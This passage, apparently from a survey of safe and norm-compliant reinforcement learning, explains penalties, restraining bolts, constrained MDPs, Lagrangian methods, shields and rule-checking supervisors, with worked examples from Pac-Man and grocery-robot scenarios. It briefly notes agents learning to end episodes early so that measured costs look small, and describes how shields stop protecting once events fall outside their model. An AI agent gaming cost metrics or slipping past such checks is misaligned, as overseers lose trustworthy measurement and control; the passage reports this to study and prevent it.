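Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to interfere with the original task as little as possible. If violations during learning harm anyone, this is the wrong choice, because a weight near the minimum gives the agent the weakest incentive to stop committing them.

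The 2022 article states that "guaranteeing" ethical behaviour means only that the optimal policy is ethical. The agent is free to break norms while it learns, though it incurs penalties for doing so.

### Restraining bolts

A penalty for a single action in a single state cannot easily express a norm about the order of events, such as a duty to pay before leaving or to make a delivery by sunset. A restraining bolt instead attaches rewards to whole sequences of events. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique for safety requirements in 2019, and Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted it to norms in 2024 in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*.

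The designer describes each kind of violation with a formula in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the relevant events. For the duty to pay before leaving, the automaton records whether the robot is carrying unpaid goods. If the robot leaves with them, the automaton enters a final state and the robot incurs a penalty. The automaton then resets, so a later theft also brings a penalty.

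The state of each automaton becomes part of the agent's state. This multiplies the entries in the agent's table and therefore the number of first violations it may commit.

De Giacomo and colleagues reward the agent for satisfying a formula. Neufeld and colleagues show that this can fail badly for norms, because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm does not apply. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it unloads at a market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives $r$ points for every step in which it complies.

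With a discount factor of 0.9, $r$ must be above 103 for the merchant to leave the tree alone. But the merchant also complies by staying where it is, and if $r$ is 60 or more, it earns more by lingering in an area full of bandits for 15 steps than by finishing its journey, so no value of $r$ meets both requirements.

Normative restraining bolts therefore penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. The merchant then earns nothing by lingering, and any penalty above 103 makes the lawful journey better than either alternative. However, the agent receives no information about a norm while it complies. The original scheme did reward compliance, but an agent that always received the reward could not tell which behaviour had earned it.

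### Ranked norms and calculated penalties

Designers originally had to find the penalties for normative restraining bolts by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) removed this step by extending the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to several ranked norms. The agent should first minimise violations of the most important norm. Among the policies that do this equally well, it should minimise violations of the next norm, and so on, with the task last. Neufeld and colleagues compute the penalties before training and prove that any policy optimal under them respects the ranking.

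In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, keep out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. The computed penalties were 15.5 points for failing to reach the market in time and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant's ordinary earnings already drew it towards the market. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant passed through the dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of a second one, even though the route through the second offered more resources.

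Ranked bolts also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which Neufeld's earlier system could not, as it gave the lesser and the greater wrong the same penalty. In another test, the merchant was forbidden to enter dangerous areas but obliged to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there. The penalty was 2.9 points for entering and a further 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods. When Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant through a dangerous area, it gave up its goods.

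Keeping a separate table for each norm lets designers suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0, without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a norm that banned taking wood and another that, from the fifteenth step, permitted the merchant to take some if it had none. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the rest alone. This works only for norms the agent has already learned. The table for an entirely new norm is empty, so no weight will make the agent comply until it has incurred the penalty for breaking that norm.

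The guarantee for several norms concerns a discounted count of violations, in which later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while one ten steps later counts as 0.35. A policy that breaks a norm twice, ten steps from now, therefore ranks above one that breaks it once immediately, though the people who suffer the violations may well disagree with that ranking.

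Neufeld and colleagues plot the agents' average rewards during training but do not count their violations. The calculated penalties, like the ethical weight, take effect only after a violation.

### Penalties found by search

For the merchant's two conflicting norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In larger environments, neither the calculation nor a table of Q-values is feasible. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replace the table with a neural network and the calculation with a search. The system trains agents with various penalties and keeps the penalties that produced the best behaviour.

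Neufeld and colleagues also replace the strict ranking of norms with a weighted sum, which scores each policy on its compliance with each norm and its success at the task. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions would never drive, because any journey carries some risk of one. In most of their experiments, each rank has ten times the weight of the one below it, so a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one.

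They tested this in Pac-Man with two learning algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. A "vegan" norm forbids the agent to eat ghosts. A "hungry" norm obliges it to eat one before its score reaches 100. The average numbers of violations per game were:

| Norm | Algorithm | Without penalties | With penalties |
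|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 3.71 | 0.009 |
| Vegan | PPO | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.73 | 0.06 |

All these figures describe policies after training. Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 agents for each setting, then tested each in 10,000 games. The vegan agents won at least as often as the others, but their scores fell from about 1,490 to between 840 and 870, largely because eating a ghost is worth 200 points.

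The results were more mixed when both norms applied and the hungry norm took priority, which meant the agent had to eat exactly one ghost. The PPO agents broke the hungry norm in under 4 per cent of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, which is close to ideal. The DQN agents broke it in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent of games. Agents trained on images of the screen learned each norm separately but not the two together. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and incurring the penalty.

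If designers search for the penalties, they no longer have a proof that the penalties are right. For one combination of norms, the DQN agents broke the two norms 0.17 and 0.21 times per game under the first set of penalties, but only 0.08 and 0.05 times under an alternative set. Raising the penalties can also make violations more frequent, as a very high penalty for breaking the vegan norm increased violations of the hungry norm.

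The search also adds many violations during training. For each set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of penalties and averaged the results over five policies for each, so 500 agents had to learn the norms from scratch over 2.5 to 20 million steps, some of them with penalties that were too small. The researchers do not report how many ghosts these agents ate during training. This does not matter in Pac-Man, but a designer who had to run such a search among people would cause violations just to find out how heavily to penalise them. The older calculation needs a lot of memory and a full model of the environment, but it finds the penalties without breaking any norms.

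### Starting from a policy that already complies

In every method so far, the agent starts with no knowledge of the norms. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead start from a policy that already complies and look for changes that improve it. They write the norm as a requirement on probabilities, for example that a robot must have a probability of at least 0.85 of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. The robot can comply with this norm and still fail in up to 15 per cent of runs.

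At each state, the algorithm calculates the probability of meeting the requirement after each possible action. It discards actions whose probability is too low and chooses the remaining action with the highest task value. It goes through the states repeatedly until no single change improves the policy.

This can leave the agent with a poor policy, because an improvement may require changes in two states at once. In one of Makarova and Abbas's examples, the algorithm improved a policy's value from 14.64 to 26.03 and stopped, although the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. They therefore also let the algorithm sometimes choose at random among the permitted actions. In their test with the hazard, with the best setting, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs.

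Makarova and Abbas state that every policy along the way satisfies the norm. If so, an agent could act on each policy in turn and always comply. But the algorithm, as they describe it, checks each state separately, which does not seem to be enough. Suppose a robot must avoid a hazard with a probability of at least 0.85. Its first move succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise ends in the hazard. Its second move is certain to succeed, so the robot meets the requirement. The algorithm then considers a more rewarding second move that succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and accepts it because the chance of success from the second state is still above 0.85. From the start, however, the robot's chance of success has fallen to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so its policy breaks the norm.

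Checking the probability from the starting state after each change would fix this, and the check would be easy to add because the algorithm has all the transition probabilities. Having them also lets it evaluate forbidden actions without taking any, so its random choices happen only in a calculation and cannot hurt anyone. An agent without the probabilities has to estimate them by acting, and it may enter the hazard while its estimates are still wrong.

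## Can a limit on violations be kept throughout training?

Designers who cannot prevent every violation can still decide how many they will accept. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step brings the agent a cost as well as a reward. If the cost is 1 for every norm violation and 0 otherwise, the agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

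where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward per episode under policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected number of violations per episode, and $d$ is the limit. With several norms, the designer can give each its own cost and its own limit.

A limit lets the designer set the number of violations allowed, instead of a penalty whose effects are hard to predict. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot committed a very large number of violations, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

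However, an agent that maximises reward under a limit will usually commit as many violations as the limit allows. The grocery robot gets 10 points for stealing and 8 for paying. If the limit is 0.1 thefts per trip, the best policy is to steal on one trip in ten, which earns an average of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$ points per trip.

### A price that rises while the limit is exceeded

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself. The agent pays a price $\lambda$ for each violation, and after each update the algorithm changes the price by

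$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the weight changes. Mathematicians call the policy the primal variable and the penalty weight the dual variable, so these algorithms are also known as primal-dual methods.

Suppose an agent commits 50 violations per episode and gains 5 points from each. The limit is 1 violation per episode, the penalty per violation starts at 0, and the step size is 0.01. Each episode raises the penalty by $0.01 \times (50 - 1) = 0.49$, so it reaches 4.9 after ten updates and 5.39 after eleven. The agent has committed 550 violations by the time the penalty exceeds the gain.

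If the agent immediately stops committing violations, the penalty falls by 0.01 per episode. After 40 episodes without a violation, the penalty is 4.99, and the agent commits another 50 violations in the next episode. From then on, one episode with 50 violations alternates with 49 episodes with none, which averages exactly 1 violation per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent commits 10,500 violations.

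A step size of 0.1 would cut the initial burst to two episodes and 100 violations but would not change the later cycle. Designers could also start with a high penalty. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agents kept to the limit but could earn much less reward. The penalty also has to come down eventually, and the agent may then discover a rewarding new way of breaking the norm before the penalty can rise again. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update.

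Real agents take time to adjust when the penalty for violations changes, which makes the swings worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the penalty is first too low to prevent violations and then so high that the agent becomes overcautious. It adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the amount over the limit and takes effect immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of automated vehicles, the share of unsafe behaviour under two Lagrangian methods oscillated in every training scenario, although each method had only one training run.

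Averages taken at the end of training don't show violations that happened earlier. The tutoring agent in *MC-CPO* (2026), which is rewarded for engagement, broke its teaching constraints in nearly every episode when violations carried no penalty. With a penalty, its violation rate fell to near zero, but only after an initial burst. A filter that blocked bad actions during evaluation did not change what the agent did in training.

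### Limiting how far each update can go

Achiam and colleagues note that primal-dual methods guarantee compliance only for the policy at convergence. They designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) so that earlier policies would also meet the limit, at least approximately. CPO calculates a new penalty weight for violations at each update rather than carrying one over from the previous update. Among policies that differ only slightly from the current one and that it estimates will meet the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

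The second condition is there because the agent has data only on the situations its current policy leads to. A very different policy would lead to other situations, where the cost estimates could be badly wrong. CPO measures the difference with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and keeps its average below a small number $\delta$. If the current policy allows such an update, the next policy satisfies

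$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_c$ is a discounted count of violations. The number $\epsilon$ is the largest change, across all states, in the expected discounted count of future violations when the agent chooses one action with the new policy and then returns to the old one.

The bound allows every update to exceed the limit, but only by a fixed amount. The excess cannot build up, because the right-hand side starts from $d$ each time, not from the previous policy's cost. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the excess is at most 1.27, so an agent with a limit of 1 could have an expected 2.27 violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the excess rises to 140. This rules nothing out, because an agent that broke the norm at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100.

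Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that never exceeds the limit if the first policy complies, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO has to estimate violations from samples and sometimes exceeds the limit, after which it makes an update that only reduces violations. In their tests, where simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples among bombs, CPO kept violations close to the limit throughout, while the primal-dual method often overcorrected or undercorrected.

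### Counting violations over the whole of training

In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* gave researchers a common set of tests for agents meant to be safe even while learning. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argued that developers would increasingly have to train agents in the real world because human behaviour is hard to simulate, and that researchers should therefore count unsafe events throughout training as well as in the finished policy.

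Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. It includes violations within the limit, since these do harm too, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They conceded that a long run can dilute early violations. If each episode in the earlier example has 100 steps, the cost rate is 0.5 after the first 11 episodes but about 0.01 after 10,000. A run whose costs vary widely can also have the same cost rate as a steady one, as they acknowledged.

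Their results show that the two kinds of measurement can differ widely. At the end of training, the excess over the limit under one Lagrangian algorithm was 1.8 per cent of the excess under PPO, which ignored the costs. The Lagrangian algorithm's cost rate over all of training was 26.5 per cent of PPO's, though the limit allowed part of that cost. CPO did much worse than the Lagrangian algorithm on both measures, at 59.3 and 64.6 per cent, but earned more than twice the reward. Achiam was an author of both papers, and he and his co-authors call this result surprising in the second.

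Later benchmarks have not settled on one measure. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, scores an agent's cost relative to a limit. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) reports one figure for the average episode under a policy and another for all of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that current metrics either ignore training or give only a general impression of it. It proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, which would distinguish a robot that brushes past a hazard ten times from one that stands in it for ten steps. It also warns that agents may learn to end episodes early, which makes the cost per episode look small.

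Theorists usually add up the excess over the limit, in one of two ways:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

In the first sum, a good episode can make up for a bad one, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls error cancellation. For the agent with 10,500 violations in 10,000 episodes, the first sum is 500. The second is 10,290, because the agent exceeded the limit by 49 in each of 210 episodes.

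Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state that they do not consider such offsetting safe in practice. They prove that their Lagrangian algorithm keeps the second sum to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a bound of the same order for another algorithm. Under such a bound, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing and can be ten times as large after a million episodes as after 10,000.

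### Staying within the limit from the first episode

Some algorithms do better if the designer can give them information in advance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent already has one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. With a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as they like, their first algorithm then stays within the limit in every episode and still learns to earn almost as much reward as possible.

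The algorithm begins by following the known policy and recording what happens. For each state-action pair, it calculates a pessimistic cost, which is the average cost so far plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. Once the known policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the algorithm considers other policies. It discards those whose pessimistic cost is above the limit and follows the remaining policy with the highest optimistic reward.

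"Zero constraint violation" means that the expected number of thefts never exceeds the limit, so the robot may well steal while it learns. In the example of the two shops, the robot could not find out whether walking straight out was theft without trying it. The algorithm uses the allowance to let the robot try. If the limit is 0.1 thefts per trip, a robot that normally pays can walk straight out with a probability of 0.1 and stay within the limit even if the food turns out to be for sale. The actual algorithm would begin with a much smaller probability.

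The distance between the known policy's cost and the limit determines how fast the agent can learn. The main term in the bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to this distance, so reducing the distance from 1 to 0.01 makes the term 100 times larger.

Liu and colleagues use a primal-dual method for an agent that knows only that a safe policy exists and how much violation to expect from it. The method starts with a limit stricter than the real one and loosens it over time. The total violation above the real limit then stays below a constant, however long training lasts. That constant can be very large because it includes the cube of the number of states, which is 64 million for 400 states. The total also lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it.

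*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out such offsetting. Its agent spends a fixed number of episodes estimating what it needs to know, and may act unsafely during them. With high probability, every policy after that is safe, so training for longer doesn't add to the excess violations.

All but the last of these proofs concern environments small enough to represent in a table. For larger ones, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent hand control to a cautious policy that its designers prepared in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the limit is 1 and the cost so far is 0.3, the agent may go ahead when the estimate is 0.5, but the cautious policy acts instead when it is 0.8.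 The agent also practises in a learned model of its surroundings, where violations harm nobody.

Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

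The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe, a model with accurate uncertainty estimates, and costs that change smoothly across situations at a rate the designer knows. The last requirement is easier to meet for driving near a tyre than for the norm against shoplifting, which can apply in one situation but not in a very similar one.

*Safe exploration* can also start from a compliant policy and never cross the boundary. In Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the agent maximises

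$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\pi)$$

where $m_i$ is the margin by which the policy satisfies limit $i$. The strength of the push away from a limit is proportional to $\eta / m_i$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The algorithm also keeps each step small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half. The guarantee extends to the slightly altered policies that the agent tries out to discover which changes would help.

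In a small simulated problem, none of this method's policies broke a limit during training, compared with 66.6 per cent of a primal-dual method's policies, or 68.9 per cent when the feedback was noisier. The researchers then trained a language model to be more helpful while keeping its average harmlessness score above a threshold. The primal-dual method fell below the threshold in 43.5 per cent of its updates, and the new method never did. However, the new method improved helpfulness less, raising the score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94.

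The language-model test adjusted only eight parameters and used other models in place of human judges. Each update used about 524,000 simulated judgements, for a total of about 157 million over 300 updates. In theory, getting twice as close to the optimum takes up to about 256 times as many judgements. The method also requires knowing how sharply the margins can change. A model with a good average score can still give harmful answers to particular prompts.

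The knowledge needed to keep violations within a limit sometimes comes from earlier violations. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), designers give robots demonstrations of the task, of failures, and of how to recover before the robots start to improve by trial and error. Somebody has to produce those failures, but can choose a time and place where they do little harm.

### Average limits and strict prohibitions

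A limit of one violation per episode on average permits 10,000 violations in 10,000 episodes, and single episodes can exceed it. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of a policy that meets its limit on average but has a 1 in 4 chance of reaching twice that limit. This could happen to an agent with a limit of 1 that breaks a norm by accident in half of all episodes. The limit allows it to deliberately commit another violation in half of all episodes. If it does so in half of the episodes with an accident, a quarter of all episodes contain two violations.

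Most people take "do not steal" to forbid every theft, not to limit how many are allowed. If a robot steals from a shop, the shopkeeper has no reason to care that it paid on its last nine visits. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), deontological ethics judges an action by whether it obeys moral rules or duties. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents such rules by giving any forbidden course of action a value of minus infinity, so no amount of reward can outweigh a violation. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue on practical grounds that where a violation is catastrophic, no number of violations is acceptable, and a positive limit misstates what the designers want.

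An average limit makes more sense for norms that people apply to conduct over time. For example, it is acceptable for a delivery robot to block a doorway briefly once a week, but not every hour. Wagner and colleagues accept limits above zero for quantities such as wear and tear or battery use. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that once violations of a safety requirement are low enough, reducing them further does not make a system meaningfully safer.

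Another argument for averages is that no policy can satisfy a strict prohibition on accidents if every action carries some risk of one. *Bounded Morality* makes a related point about rules, which is that the set of permitted plans generally shrinks, and can become empty, as the agent has to consider more people and longer periods. Makarova and Abbas contrast their logical constraints with the numerical limits of constrained Markov decision processes, but their robot's duty to avoid a hazard also includes a numerical limit, a probability of at least 0.85.

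These considerations favour different limits for different norms. A designer can set a small positive limit on accidental collisions and a limit of zero on theft. The zero limit strictly prohibits theft even though it applies to an average. Costs cannot be negative, so the expected number of thefts is zero only if the probability of any theft is zero.

But the guarantees for learning no longer hold under a strict prohibition, where the limit is zero, because all three methods need some allowance to explore. Liu and colleagues need a known policy with a cost below the limit, and no cost is below zero. Chen and colleagues need a starting policy with a positive margin, but even perfect compliance leaves a margin of zero. The agent of Wendl and colleagues may choose its own actions only while its estimated cost is below the limit, so it would always follow the cautious policy.

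Wagner and colleagues train agents with a limit of zero. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could produce, and within that constraint the algorithm increases the reward. The idealised version of the algorithm moves the expected cost towards zero in a finite environment where compliance is possible. The agent still breaks the norm along the way, but the researchers treat those violations as outside the scope of their work because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

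## Can a rule checker block forbidden actions while the agent learns?

Under a strict prohibition, an agent cannot try an action to find out whether it is forbidden, so it needs another source of information. One possibility is a shield, a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces it if it breaks a norm. If the shield works, the agent complies even when it chooses actions at random.

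Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute a shield from a written rule and a rough model of the environment. They consider such a model unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the situation. In the two-shop example, a shield could prevent theft in shop A and still allow the quick way out in shop B, but only if its designers knew which shop sells its food.

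### Computing the safe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, where $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next time step". Two of them are

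$$G(\text{level} < 100)$$

$$G\big((\text{closed} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

The longer formula requires a newly opened valve to stay open for two more seconds. Every rule must be a safety specification, meaning that a violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone later. "Never leave without paying" qualifies, but "Pay at some point" doesn't, because a customer who hasn't paid yet still could. As with restraining bolts, software converts the formulas into an automaton, which here leaves its set of safe states when a violation occurs. Later work such as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also starts from such an automaton.

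The designer's model lists what could happen in the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The model contains no probabilities and omits energy use, which doesn't affect the rules.

The algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment. In each turn, the environment picks any water level the model allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The algorithm finds every state from which the environment could force a violation, however well the controller plays. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the tank out of those states.

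The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve could let in 6 litres over three seconds while nothing flows out, raising the level from 94 to 100.

A shield can therefore step in well before a violation. For example, the grocery robot's shop might have a one-way gate between the till and the door. Once the robot has gone through the gate with unpaid goods, it can only steal them or stand still and block the exit, and both break a norm. A shield with an accurate floor plan would stop the robot at the gate.

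### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Designers can attach a post-posed shield to an agent that has finished learning. They can also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action that the agent chose, the designers have to decide what the agent should learn about the blocked action. They can penalize the choice, and because the shield has already stopped the action, the agent can learn the norm without breaking it. Alternatively, they can credit the blocked action with the reward for its replacement, but then the agent has no reason to avoid choosing the forbidden action.

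### The guarantee and the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the model covers everything the environment can do, the agent never violates the specification, during training or afterwards. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, no matter how fast the agent learns. The shield always leaves at least one action open, and it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

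Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one. A preemptive shield removes the forbidden state-action pairs from the problem, so a Q-learning agent can try every remaining pair infinitely often, as the convergence theorem requires, without breaking a rule. In general, the agent must also observe the shield's internal state, which adds entries to its Q-table.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. The algorithm counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the controller, because no controller could plan for it. After such an event, the shield permits every action. If a burst pipe let 20 litres into the tank in one second, the shield would stop protecting the tank just as it was filling unusually fast.

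A model that allows for too many possibilities makes the shield too restrictive. Because the model contains no probabilities, the shield treats a one-in-a-million accident like a likely one and blocks actions that would almost always be fine. If every action carries some risk of a violation, as may be the case for a robot in a crowded shop, no shield of this kind can be built.

In experiments with two small grid worlds, only agents without a shield received negative rewards. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall while it learned to drive around a block, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the rules were that a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and could not surface early without any rescued divers. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. The reported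 times for computing a shield were all two seconds or less.

Shields often sped up learning because the agent could update its estimates for several ranked actions after one step. In one grid world, however, agents penalized for blocked attempts settled on a worse route than an agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized. Penalties that help an agent learn the norm can therefore make the task harder to learn.

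These tests were easy for the shield because it had accurate information. In the grid worlds, it had an exact model. In *Seaquest*, it received the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The results do not show how well a shield works when its information is wrong.

### Exceptions, and duties that follow a violation

Temporal logic suits rules such as "never hit a wall" better than it suits most laws and social norms. A temporal formula only separates sequences of events that satisfy it from those that don't. It has no natural way to express a permission that overrides a prohibition, so the designer has to write every exception into the prohibition itself. For example, a ban on proceeding at a red light becomes "never proceed at a red light unless you are turning right and it is safe". If a new law also exempts ambulances, the designer has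 to rewrite the formula and compute a new shield. Neufeld warns that people can easily make mistakes when they translate a whole system of norms this way.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated, cause a deeper problem. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a violation as the combination of an obligation and the fact that the agent has not met it. Linear temporal logic can express that fact but cannot derive a further obligation from the combination.

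Suppose the grocery robot has left without paying. The formula "never leave without paying" is now false whether or not the robot goes back, so it gives no reason to prefer going back. The designer could change the formula to "never leave without paying unless you then go back and pay", but this would make it acceptable to steal and return. Ranked restraining bolts avoid this problem, but a shield doesn't, because it only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. An agent behind a perfect shield would never have to make amends, but it might have to if the shield failed or every available action broke a rule.

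### Checking actions with a theorem prover

In defeasible deontic logic, later information can overturn a conclusion about what is obligatory. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules hold unless something defeats them, and defeaters can block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. A priority ordering settles conflicts between rules. In the red light example, the prohibition is a defeasible rule and the permission to turn right is a defeater. When the law changes, the designer can add another defeater without changing the old rules.

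In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a rule checker on this logic and tested it on Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only when they are "scared", which happens after he eats a power pellet. Suppose a scared ghost is just north of Pac-Man.

1. A translator turns the characters' positions into facts and the norms into rules. One of the rules is that moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach in that direction.
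2. A theorem prover derives from these that Pac-Man must not go north.
3. The supervisor removes "north" from the list of possible actions.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among those that remain.

Ghosts move unpredictably, so the supervisor also forbids a move if a scared ghost might enter the same cell.

Sometimes no available action complies with the norms, for example when Pac-Man is trapped in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by scoring each action. It assumes that the agent is obliged to take the action, counts the norms that agree with this assumption and subtracts the number that conflict with it. The agent may take any action with the highest score. Every norm has the same weight, so, other things being equal, an action that breaks one grave norm scores higher than one that breaks two trivial norms.

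Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on agents that had already finished training, running 100 games per test. An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. Its average score fell from 1,503.5 to 1,211.7, largely because it no longer earned points for eating ghosts, but it won slightly more games.

Unlike a shield, the supervisor requires no model of how the environment changes, because it labels the current state and checks one action at a time. The designers can even change the norms while the agent is running. But without a model, the supervisor cannot predict where an action will lead. Going through the one-way gate with unpaid goods breaks no norm, so the supervisor would let the robot through, and the only options left would be theft or a blocked exit.

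### Penalties in training and a filter in use

Neufeld later used the supervisor in two ways. During training, it allowed every action and assigned a penalty to the forbidden ones. During the test games, it could also filter actions. In the small Pac-Man game described earlier, with one ghost on a grid of 15 cells, the results of the 1,000 test games were as follows:

| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
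|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| With norm penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| With norm penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter was off during training, so the table doesn't measure the effect of blocking forbidden actions while an agent learns.

In the table, the ordinary agent, which had not learned about the norm, complied perfectly with the filter on but won less than half of its games. Neufeld compares it to a self-driving car that follows a road until it reaches private land, learns only there that it may not go on, and has to turn back. A car that knew about the prohibition would have taken another route from the start. The agents trained with penalties had learned to plan around the norm, and the filter stopped nearly all their remaining violations without reducing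 their performance.

The results were less clear-cut in a larger maze with two ghosts, where agents estimated Q-values from features of the state. Over 1,000 test games, the ordinary agent ate 1,669 ghosts. The filter alone reduced this to 43, penalties alone to 34, and the two together to 21. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be chance, but the combination did clearly better than the filter alone. Neufeld explains this by noting that the filter can only react once Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts, while an agent trained with penalties learns to avoid some of these traps.

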